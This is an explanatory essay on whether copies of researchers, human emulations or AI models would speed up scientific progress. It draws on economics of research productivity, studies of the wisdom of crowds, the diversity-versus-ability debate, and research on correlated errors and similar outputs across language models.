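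Copies could also make experiments on people far more informative. To find out whether meditation helps, researchers today assign a large number of people at random to meditate or not, and hope that the other differences between them average out. Karnofsky points out that a digital person could make a copy who meditated for several years and then compare herself with that copy. The two would start out identical, so any later difference between them would have far fewer other explanations. The result might not apply to anyone else, so researchers would still need to copy many different people, but fewer than the number of volunteers they need today. Karnofsky hopes that social science might then progress as impressively as the natural sciences.

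### Why copies might make good colleagues

Suppose a project leader at a drug company realises that her drug probably won't work. The company would be better off closing the project, but she might lose her job, so she has a reason to sound hopeful. The company therefore pays other people to check what she tells it, and she spends time preparing for their visits. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the company as the principal and the employee as its agent. If everyone at the company cared only about finding a drug that worked, she would tell them that hers probably wouldn't.

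Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, thinks that problems like this keep firms from growing. Large firms have some advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. But in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) explains that the cost of getting people to work together rises faster than their number, and beyond a certain size it cancels out the advantages. He then imagines a company staffed by copies of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can), all trying to do what the chief executive wants. They would have no reason to hide information from each other or waste time on looking good, so the company could grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai doesn't see why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

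Patel applies the same idea to Google. Sundar Pichai can't oversee 200,000 employees himself, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and answer every customer. Google could also copy a team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once. Patel cites the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because organising work inside a firm is often cheaper than buying it on the market. If organising work inside a firm becomes cheaper still, firms should get bigger.

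But Patel doesn't think one firm will necessarily take over the economy. A very large company might lose touch with what customers want, and it would need profits and losses to correct its plans. The principal-agent problem would also get worse between shareholders and the AIs running the company, because the AIs would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know as little as they do now. He says he is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

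Shulman had already made a similar argument about ems. Employers today can't see an employee's motives. With ems, they could exhaustively test one saved state, using psychological tests and staged situations, and the results would at first apply to every copy made from it. He calls a group of related ems a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He expects such groups to outcompete ems who care mainly about their own survival, partly because the groups could delete and replace members without anyone objecting.

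Some people might agree to be deleted every hour and replaced by a fresher copy. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. But someone could hold that view and still refuse to be deleted every hour.

### What shared goals leave unsolved

Two people with identical characters can still want different things to happen. If Doudna wants someone to cure a disease, all her copies want the same thing, and each will be happy if another succeeds. If she wants to cure it herself, so does each copy, and they become rivals. At most three of them could share a Nobel Prize. The copies would also all remember buying the same house and marrying the same person, and they would all want to go home to them. Dai avoids this problem by imagining AIs that, unlike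 people, all want whatever the chief executive wants.

Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could solve much of this. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade would give ems most of the benefits that Shulman attributes to shared values. Ems even have an advantage, because they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. A scientist could likewise decide which copy would get the house before she stepped into the Duplicator, and both copies would remember agreeing to it. But the copy who ended up in a rented flat might no longer agree a year later, and the scientist's husband might object too.

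Copies also begin to change as soon as they separate. Shulman suggests that they could consent to being deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies of the original state before their values drift. Hanson objects that this would greatly reduce innovation, because copies who have adapted to different tasks can't easily merge everything they've learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than a specialist.

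Dai accepts a similar trade-off for ems. He writes that assigning each task to the em who does it best produces ems with different values, although he thinks AGI copies could probably specialise without this happening. Human copies would therefore lose some of the benefits of working together as they branched into different fields. A Doudna who has spent fifteen years among physicists will know a great deal that her colleagues in biology don't, but she may also have adopted the physicists' views about biology. Restoring her to her original state every month would keep her loyal to her colleagues, but it would also prevent her from becoming a physicist.

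Hanson grants that copies would get on somewhat better than strangers. He expects that all the workers in some jobs would be copies of one intensively trained em, making it easier for them to cooperate. But in nature and in human organisations, he sees strong loyalty mostly in small groups, such as teams and firms, and much less in whole nations. So copies might run somewhat larger organisations than we do, but he sees no reason to expect them to run a whole civilisation.

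Even copies who agreed about everything would have to tell each other what they had found. If each of a hundred copies wrote a daily summary that took five minutes to read, each would need more than eight hours a day to read the other ninety-nine. Copies would understand each other's abbreviations, and for a while they could guess much of what the others were thinking, but later they would need small teams and managers, as other large groups of people do.

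Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion under Dai's post. When he had worked in large companies, his interests hadn't seemed to conflict with the company's, but its plan was too big and complicated for him to understand. Dai replied that each division could operate like a separate company, under a chief executive who looked for the rare cases where coordination would be worthwhile. Shah worried that such divisions would no longer have to compete with outside firms, and Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts for each and close the ones that weren't worth their losses. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest were the larger problem, but Dai remained somewhat unsure because Hanson had warned that people with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly.

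Patel expects AI copies to avoid most of this. They could send each other their internal numerical states instead of sentences, and a central model could absorb what all of them had learned. Human copies couldn't do that. But Patel wonders in a footnote whether AIs might do better to keep using something like words, since compressing a thought into a short message can turn a mass of information into an insight.

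## How quickly do returns fall as copies are added?

Even if a thousand copies cooperated perfectly, they wouldn't make discoveries a thousand times as fast as one researcher. Some would repeat what others were doing, and some work can't start until other work has finished.

Price's analogy of blindfolded apple pickers shows how repetition grows with the number of researchers. If ten people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples, they will usually get ten. A hundred people will get about 95, and a thousand will get about 632. Ten thousand people will get nearly all of the apples, but that is only 58 percent more than a thousand people would get. Repetition hardly matters while good problems far outnumber researchers, but it matters a great deal as more researchers are added. Copies could avoid some repetition by dividing up the problems beforehand, although copies who think alike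 may also tend to choose the same ones.

Dividing up the work doesn't help when one step depends on another. A chemist who needs this month's result to design next month's experiment can't give that experiment to a copy today. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 months, and ten of those months are steps that must be done in order. If copies can split the other 90 months perfectly, ten researchers will finish in 19 months, a hundred in just under 11, and a thousand in just over 10. More copies will never get the project below ten months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it also applies to how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

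### What λ does to a thousand copies

The idea production function represents these losses with the duplication parameter, λ. If research effort is multiplied by *k* while the level of technology stays the same, the pace of progress is multiplied by *k*^λ.

| Research effort | Pace if λ = 0.2 | Pace if λ = 0.75 | Pace if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 5.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 2.5 times | 32 times | 100 times |
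| 1,000 times | 4 times | 178 times | 1,000 times |

One more researcher adds λ times the average researcher's contribution, or a fifth of it at λ = 0.2. The number of copies worth paying for therefore depends heavily on λ. Suppose one researcher working alone produces work worth $10 million a year to a laboratory, each researcher costs $1 million a year, and the value of the work rises in proportion to the pace of progress. The laboratory would profit most from employing two researchers at λ = 0.2 and more than 3,100 at λ = 0.75.

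The multiples in the table depend on how much research was already going on. A thousand copies of a woman who does the work of twenty would add 20,000 effective researchers. In a field that had 200, effort would rise about a hundredfold, and returns would fall steeply. In a country with two million, effort would rise by 1 percent and progress would speed up by about λ percent. The copies would therefore do much better spread over many fields than crowded into one, provided they could learn the others.

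The table's bottom row also goes far beyond anything researchers have observed. With a constant λ, the pace keeps rising as long as copies are added, but the chemist's chain of experiments sets a firm limit on it. An estimate of λ from modest expansions of research could be accurate for those expansions but much too high for a thousandfold one.

### How well do we know λ?

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates of how much new knowledge increases with research resources. (Economists say researchers "step on toes" when they get in each other's way.) The average estimate was about 0.2, meaning that 1% more resources produces about 0.2% more new knowledge. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in effort would only quadruple the pace.

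We shouldn't put too much weight on that average. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be a fair sample of what researchers found. Estimates also varied between studies. They tended to be higher in studies that measured research resources by labour, allowed for international links, or used instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of research effort from other things that change with it. They were lower in studies of rich countries alone. Copying adds labour, so the labour-based estimates are probably more relevant here, which is a reason to expect a figure above 0.2.

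Growth modellers often assume a value nearer 0.75, based more on judgement than measurement. Researchers clearly duplicate each other's work, so λ should be below 1. But firms and governments keep hiring more researchers, which makes it hard to believe that an extra one adds only a fifth as much as the average one. Hiring is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a firm can profit from a researcher who merely beats a rival to a discovery, even if the world gains almost nothing.

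Ordinary growth statistics don't settle the value of λ either. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model of AI research, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the data identify λ only jointly with the other parameters. If research effort grows by 2.6 percent a year and technology by a steady 1.5 percent, the equation implies that β, the difficulty parameter, is about 1.73 times λ. Those growth rates fit equally well if researchers never duplicate each other and ideas get harder to find very quickly (λ = 1, β = 1.73), if duplication is severe and ideas get harder to find only slowly (λ = 0.2, β = 0.35), or if the values lie in between (λ = 0.75, β = 1.3).

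Economists need only the ratio to forecast long-run growth, but the immediate effect of copying depends on λ alone. To measure λ separately, they would want a sudden, large increase in research effort, such as the Duplicator would produce. They could then see how much the pace of progress jumped before technology had advanced far enough to make new ideas harder to find.

### When researchers get harder to find

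When research expanded in the past, many of the new researchers were probably less able than the existing ones, a drawback that copying would avoid. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how much difference this drawback made in the United States.

The number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, but technology did not grow any faster, so each researcher added much less to growth. Economists usually conclude that ideas have become harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu argue that good researchers have also become harder to find.

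People in the model differ in how much they would gain from college, how good they would be at research, and how good they would be at other graduate jobs. They first decide whether college is worth the cost. Those who go then choose between research and other graduate work, based on pay and how much they would like the work. When the rewards for graduates rise, more people go to college. If these newcomers are less able than the existing graduates, the average ability of graduates falls, and so does the average ability of researchers.

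Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They used the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people what they mainly do at work, and counted people as researchers if they had science or engineering jobs and answered "research" or "development". They then used census data to extend the estimates back to 1960. Researchers rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent of the labour force because graduates rose from about 10 to 37 percent. The share of graduates working in research fell from 5.6 to about 3.7 percent.

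Earnings also became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates, as we would expect if colleges were admitting people with a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu also followed people who answered the survey more than once between 2010 and 2015. Researchers who later left research had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed. Other graduates who later moved into research had been earning almost 20 percent more than those who didn't. If the people who switch are those for whom the choice was close, the borderline researcher is less able than the average researcher.

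Ekerdt and Wu fitted the model to these facts and found that the average ability of American researchers had fallen by about 49 percent. The expansion of college explains essentially all of the decline. Graduates' choices between research and other work slightly raised the average, because research took a smaller share of them and kept the better ones. The decline doesn't mean that the best researchers got worse, only that they had many more colleagues who would not have gone into research in 1960.

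Ekerdt and Wu examine how this changes the usual conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. They assume that the number of researchers grew by 2.6 percent a year and technology by 1.5 percent, which means that research productivity per head fell by about 2.6 percent a year. Falling ability accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of that, or 46 percent of the decline. (A sixfold increase in researchers over 57 years is closer to 3.1 percent a year, which would reduce the share to about 37 percent.) Ekerdt and Wu also assume that λ is 1, and allowing for ability lowers their estimate of β from 1.72 to 0.93. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the lower β implies long-run growth in income per person of 1.08 percent a year instead of 0.58 percent.

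The 49 percent estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the whole increase in inequality among graduates came from changes in who went to college. Earnings also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, so something else may also have contributed. Ekerdt and Wu doubt that causes common to all workers mattered much, because researchers' earnings varied much less than those of workers without degrees. Pay is also an imperfect guide to research ability.

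Other research gives the general idea some support. Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that graduates' wage advantage would have been about 32 percent larger if their average ability had not fallen, and an earlier study by Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee estimated around 30 percent. Ekerdt and Wu also cite research by Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato on Denmark, where the average IQ of people starting doctorates dropped substantially after a 2002 policy change expanded doctoral enrolment.

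### Why past expansions may understate the gain from copying

The United States had six times as many researchers in 2017 as in 1960, but their average ability was about half as high, so it had only about three times as many effective researchers. If it had reached the same number by copying its 1960 researchers, it would have had six times as many effective researchers. At λ = 0.75 and a given level of technology, this would have multiplied the pace of progress by 3.8, compared with 2.3 for the actual increase. Copying only the best of the 1960 researchers would have increased the pace further.

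Falling ability can also make λ look too low. Suppose the true value is 1, and the number of researchers rises sixfold but the number of effective researchers only triples. Ideas would then be produced three times as fast, and an economist who counted heads would conclude that λ was only about 0.61. Economists often measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average wage of graduates, but Ekerdt and Wu show that this doesn't correct the error, because the average wage also reflects the fall in ability.

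But copying would not remove true duplication, where several researchers do the same work. Duplication rises with the total number of researchers, and copies add to that number like anyone else. Researchers' ability, by contrast, falls only while research takes a growing share of the workforce.

It is hard to say how much falling ability has lowered the published estimates of λ. If falling ability were the main problem, estimates based on headcounts should be lower than those based on spending, because spending includes the higher pay of better researchers. But Sequeira and Neves found that estimates based on labour tended to be higher. This may be because, when good scientists are scarce, part of any new research money goes into higher salaries for the same people, so spending rises more than effort. Copying would avoid that problem too, since it increases the supply of scientists.

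### One fast copy or many slow ones

The Duplicator can only make more people, but a brain emulation or an AI model could also run faster. If we count an emulation running at ten times human speed as ten researchers, the equation applies λ to speed as well as to the number of copies. That seems wrong, because Tadepalli describes λ as the loss from duplicated effort when research is done in parallel. A single researcher thinking ten times as fast does the same work in the same order in a tenth of the time, with nobody working in parallel with her.

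If everything she needs speeds up too, *N* copies running at *s* times normal speed should multiply the pace by *s* × *N*^λ. Suppose the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, and a laboratory can afford to run 100 ems at normal speed.

| How the laboratory uses its budget | Pace if λ = 0.2 | Pace if λ = 0.75 | Pace if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies at normal speed | 2.5 times | 32 times | 100 times |
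| 10 copies at 10 times normal speed | 16 times | 56 times | 100 times |
| 1 copy at 100 times normal speed | 100 times | 100 times | 100 times |

Speed is especially valuable when each step depends on the last. The project that would take one researcher 100 months takes a hundred copies almost 11 months, because they can't shorten the chain of dependent steps. One researcher at a hundred times normal speed would finish in a month. But if a thousand possible solutions need checking and the result of one check doesn't help with the next, a thousand copies finish as quickly as one copy running a thousand times as fast.

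These figures are the best case for speed. A faster mind doesn't make cells grow faster, so an em in biology might spend most of her life waiting. At a hundred times normal speed, she would finish a forty-year career in about five months. By then she might be as set in her ways as any scientist after forty years, and she would have learned only one career's worth of science. Ten copies at a tenth of her speed could each learn a different field. A laboratory would probably want both, with more speed for theoretical work and more copies for searches that are easy to divide.

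### Can enough ordinary researchers replace an exceptional one?

The idea production function adds up everyone's ability to get *R*, so someone who does the work of twenty average researchers can always be replaced by twenty average researchers. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the equation is right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, and doing well at one can't easily make up for doing badly at another.

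Whether he is right depends a lot on how easily a good idea can be recognised. Suppose a discovery takes five steps. An expert has a 50 percent chance of getting each step right, and a student has a 1 percent chance. The expert gets all five right about 3 percent of the time, while a student does so once in ten billion attempts. It would therefore take roughly 300 million students working separately to match the expert.

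But suppose anyone can recognise a correct step once somebody has found it. If 69 students try the first step, there is an even chance that at least one will get it right. They can then all move on to the second step together, so 69 students do as well as the expert.

Mathematics is sometimes like the second case, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Choosing a research programme is more like the first, since it may take years to discover that a promising direction leads nowhere. Adding students then produces more bad ideas as well as more good ones, and somebody with good judgement still has to choose between them. There may also be steps that a student has no chance of getting right, and adding more students would not help with those.

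Merton's study of Lord Kelvin gives some support to the idea that a larger number of less able people can replace one exceptional person. But the people who matched Kelvin's discoveries were at least good scientists, so the study is little evidence that first-year students could do the same.

If Tadepalli is right, a star's copies are worth more than her output suggests. Bertolotti and colleagues' ratio of 29 would be a reasonable guide to a copy's value for work that both strong and weak professors can do. But if only the stronger professor can solve a problem, no number of weaker ones would be enough, and the laboratory should be willing to pay far more for the copy. It might still hire ordinary researchers for the rest of the work if they cost less.

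But copying the best researcher doesn't raise the limit of what he can do. The equation doesn't include this limit, so it implies that enough Radfords could outdo any better researcher, just as enough students could outdo Radford. Tadepalli makes the same objection to the idea that many copies of a weaker AI can replace a stronger one. A thousand copies of Radford might well solve a problem that he failed to solve because he ran out of time or was unlucky, but they would probably all fail if it needed a way of thinking that he didn't have.

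## Would copies of one person think too much alike?

Copies of a scientist would share her habits of thought, including the bad ones. How much that matters depends partly on whether they are making a judgement or searching for an answer that anyone could recognise as correct.

### The arithmetic of similar minds

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

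1 − (1−p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to. If the chance is zero, even a million copies will all fail. The scientist may not know which case she is in. She learns very little from failing ten times, because even with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, ten attempts all fail 90 percent of the time.

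This formula assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Many scientific questions are matters of judgement, such as whether a line of research deserves another ten years, and a group may have to settle them by combining opinions. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from one judge to the next, but leaves the errors that they share. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two equally accurate judges, which is also the share of their squared error that averaging can't remove. The average of *n* judges then has ρ + (1−ρ)/n times the squared error of one judge, so the group is worth

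n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

judges whose errors are independent.

| Number of copies | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between copies' judgments is ρ = 0.1, the first hundred copies are worth about nine independent judges, and the next nine hundred add less than one more. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is ten judges. The idea production function does not account for this correlation, so an estimate of λ from research by different people could be too high for copies of one person.

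### Asking one person many times

Psychologists have asked the same person the same question many times, which is a little like asking several fresh copies of that person. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed 63 people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds each and asked them to guess how many there were. The boxes held six different numbers of asterisks, and each person saw each number ten times, in different arrangements. Another 62 people did the same after twelve practice rounds in which they learned the right answer.

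Fiechter and Kornell measured each error as a fraction of the true number, squared it, and fitted the results to *a*/*t* + *b*, where *t* is the number of guesses averaged. Averaging more guesses shrinks *a*/*t* toward zero but leaves *b* unchanged. The last column below is (*a* + *b*)/*b*, calculated from their values.

| Whose guesses | *a* | *b* | Most independent judges they could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
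| One untrained person's | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| Different untrained people's | 0.10 | 0.045 | 3.2 |
| One trained person's | 0.005 | 0.021 | 1.2 |
| Different trained people's | 0.024 | 0.003 | 9 |

Practice made people much more accurate, but each person then gave nearly the same answer every time. Fiechter and Kornell found good evidence that averaging one trained person's guesses brought no benefit. Averaging the guesses of two trained people would give a squared error of about 0.015, lower than one trained person could achieve with any number of guesses. This weakens the case for copying, since a laboratory would presumably want copies of experts.

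Other research supports this. *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), a University of Amsterdam press release about research by Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem, reports that averaging a large number of one person's estimates is hardly ever better than averaging two from different people. By the formula above, one person's errors therefore correlate at about 0.5 or more. But estimating a quantity is very different from planning an experiment, and a copy who had spent a month thinking separately might say something new.

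### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known argument for mixing different minds is mathematical. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a random team from a diverse pool typically outperforms a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals in a large pool tend to resemble each other. According to *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a University of Michigan article about the research, diversity here meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience.

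Hong and Page treated a problem as a landscape in which the highest point is the best answer. Each solver starts somewhere and follows her own method until she gets stuck. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- A solver never ends up lower than she began, and if she starts again from where she stopped, she gets no further.
- Every solver sometimes gets stuck below the highest point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck below the highest point, some other solver can improve on her answer.
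- One solver has a better average result than all the others.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), attacked the theorem as trivial. (She also found an error, which disappears if no two points have the same height.) She illustrated the proof with six solvers, numbered like the faces of a die, with number 1 the best. Fifty throws of the die will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six solvers, who can always get each other unstuck. But the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws will all be number 1. These fifty copies do no better than one, because they all use the same method and can't help each other when they get stuck.

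Thompson objected that employers can't hire fifty people from six applicants. With the Duplicator they could, so the theorem fits copying far better than hiring. But we can't use it to judge whether copies are useful, because its first assumption already makes them useless. Thompson called this assumption artificial because it rules out any intelligent division of work. She wrote that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably wouldn't. Ten copies of one painter would probably divide the work too.

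*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends Hong and Page, calling Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) agrees with Thompson and proves a rival theorem, in which solvers can disagree and ability beats diversity. Both results seem to depend mostly on the assumptions chosen.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation. Copies don't help in it either, but teams don't have to include every kind of solver. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, repeated it with a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100. A solver has three numbers between 1 and 12, such as 4, 12 and 5, and tries steps of those lengths until none leads to a higher point. Team members take turns, each starting from the highest point the last one reached. Teams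 of nine random solvers averaged 94.8, teams of the nine best averaged 92.5, and the random team scored higher 97.6 percent of the time.

The best solvers lost because they were almost copies of each other. On one landscape, all nine used steps of 4 and 12. But a random landscape leaves little room for ability, and a solver who did well on one did little better than average on the next. So Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, giving nearby points similar heights. Good solvers then did well on one landscape after another, and the team of the best slightly outperformed the random team once the landscapes were smooth enough. Random teams won again when solvers could use a wider range of steps. Mixed teams often did best of all. In one version, where everyone searched at once and then continued from the highest point anyone had found, the ideal team of nine included three or four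 of the best solvers.

Thompson thought random teams won because they were random, and found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than typical random ones. Grim and colleagues found that their most diverse teams did better. They may disagree because they measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which counts the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they use the same steps. Grim and colleagues built teams that repeated as few steps as possible. If that explains the disagreement, teams benefit from new methods rather than from the same steps in a new order, and copies would need to learn some new methods.

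None of this shows how much real researchers gain from diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models aren't reliable evidence of when it does. Experiments on real groups suggest that whether diversity or ability matters more depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more for estimating quantities, and ability tends to matter more for difficult mathematical or technical problems. Copies of a great mathematician may therefore lose less from being alike than copies of a great forecaster.

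### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, the anthropologists Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) make a broader case for variety. They argue that innovation doesn't need a heroic genius any more than a thought needs a particular neuron. People learn from each other, and new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements, and combinations of previously separate ideas. Albert Einstein, for example, examined patents on devices for synchronising clocks, and such devices later appeared in his thought experiments.

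Copies would be well suited to making accidental discoveries. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after a mould drifted in through an open window and killed his bacteria, and a thousand Flemings would have had more chances for such an accident. Combining separate ideas would be harder for people with the same ideas. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelled among islands before arriving at natural selection. If two quite different men could reach the same theory from similar experiences, copies who had read the same books would probably do so even more often.

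Henrich's model of learning shows why variety might matter so much. Each generation tries to imitate the most skilled person it can find. Most learners fall short by about some gap *g*, but a few surpass her by luck or by mistake, and the best of them becomes the next person to imitate. If *v* measures how widely the learners' results vary, then for the curve that Henrich used, the best of *N* learners will on average surpass the person they imitated by

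v(ln N + 0.58) − g

Progress rises in direct proportion to variety but only with the logarithm of the number of learners. If the gap is the same, a thousand learners would make as much progress as 1.8 million who varied half as much. The Duplicator would remove the gap, because a copy starts with all the original's skill, but it would probably also reduce variety.

Muthukrishna and Henrich cite evidence that Pacific islands with more people and more contact with other islands had more tools, and more complex ones. They also cite findings that patents rise faster than population as cities grow, and that people in laboratory experiments who could learn from several others combined what they had seen and became better at complicated tasks than people who could learn from only one. But these results mostly concern the number of people and the connections between them, which copies could supply.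 The evidence about variety is weaker. Across 68 countries, those whose people differed more in their values and beliefs also had more innovation, but these countries differ from the rest in many other ways.

### What copies of AI models do

AI models are the closest thing to minds that anyone has copied exactly. Identical copies of a language model can still give different answers, because the model normally picks each word partly at random.

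In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt the same problems many times, including those in SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported bugs in real software with automatic tests that check each fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a coding model that is now well out of date, solved 15.9 percent of these problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. With 250 attempts, it solved more than the best system of the time did with one, which was 43 percent.

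By the formula for repeated attempts, if the model had had a 15.9 percent chance of solving each problem, it would have solved 82 percent of them in ten attempts and practically all in 250. It must instead have had a good chance on some problems and little or no chance on many others. Brown and colleagues found that the share solved often rises by a similar amount each time the number of attempts is multiplied by a fixed factor. In those cases, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 helps about as much as going from ten to 100.

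Using different models adds less variety than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how different models answered the same multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The same was true of 20 models that rated how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched.

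Some of this agreement must come from the questions. Examiners write wrong answers to be tempting, so people who get a question wrong would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Still, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on some of them every model gave the same wrong answer.

Newer results suggest that voting doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote got 84.3 percent of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. If their mistakes had been independent, 15 models that each knew only 70 percent of the answers would have had a correct majority about 95 percent of the time. At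 least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Repeated attempts worked much better on software because tests could identify the successful attempt.

### Do AI models have the same ideas?

Questions without a right answer are closer to what we want from a creative person. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected questions that people had sent to chatbots and chose 100 that had many possible good answers. They asked each model every question 50 times. They measured how similar the answers were with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two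 models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores make the models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a question did not explain all of the similarity.

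They also counted the ideas directly. When 15 recent models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. For 43 models from the earlier study, the figure was 90.2 percent. Other comparisons included a sculptor, a glacier and a pickpocket, but most of these were rare. A thousand copies with this distribution would produce some unusual metaphors, but they would mostly compare time to a river.

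People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so perhaps a thousand people would do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people recruited online, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that different models' answers were much more alike than different people's.

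Asking for originality helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried instructions such as telling the model it was a poet who avoided clichés. The answers became much more varied by the numerical measures, and the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the most effective instructions. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that increase could easily have been due to chance. Some of the extra variety was probably in the wording.

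### How much variety could copies regain?

Copies of one person could begin with different minds if they were taken at different times. A copy taken from an earlier state would know less than the original, but she would also have had less time to become attached to her theories. Even a short separation seems to help. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions twice. Averaging each person's two answers improved accuracy more when the second answer came three weeks later than when it came immediately.

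Copies could also train in different fields, in case the original's training doesn't suit the problem. Suppose the original has no chance of solving a problem, but one of ten other kinds of training would give her a 1 percent chance per attempt. A thousand copies with only her existing training would all fail. If a hundred copies took each of the ten kinds, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63 percent. But spreading copies across fields can reduce the chance of success when the original's training already suits the problem. If that training gave her a 1 percent chance per attempt, a thousand copies who kept to it would almost certainly succeed.

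These copies might do best if they didn't mix too much. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports computer simulations in which groups did better in the long run when people with similar knowledge stayed near each other, because this preserved differences across the network. Mixing people with different abilities also helped. A laboratory might therefore keep its physicist copies together but give them colleagues who weren't copies.

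Nobody knows how much leading different lives would reduce the correlation between copies' errors. Halving the correlation only doubles the number of independent judges the copies can equal at most, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise that limit from 1.25 to 2.5. Copying more people might be easier than making one person's copies differ. For example, copies of the same person might still correlate at 0.5 after leading different lives, while different people might correlate at 0.1.

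| How the laboratory gets 1,000 researchers | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of one person | 2.0 |
| 100 copies of each of ten people | 7.1 |
| 10 copies of each of a hundred people | 9.6 |
| 1,000 different people | 9.9 |

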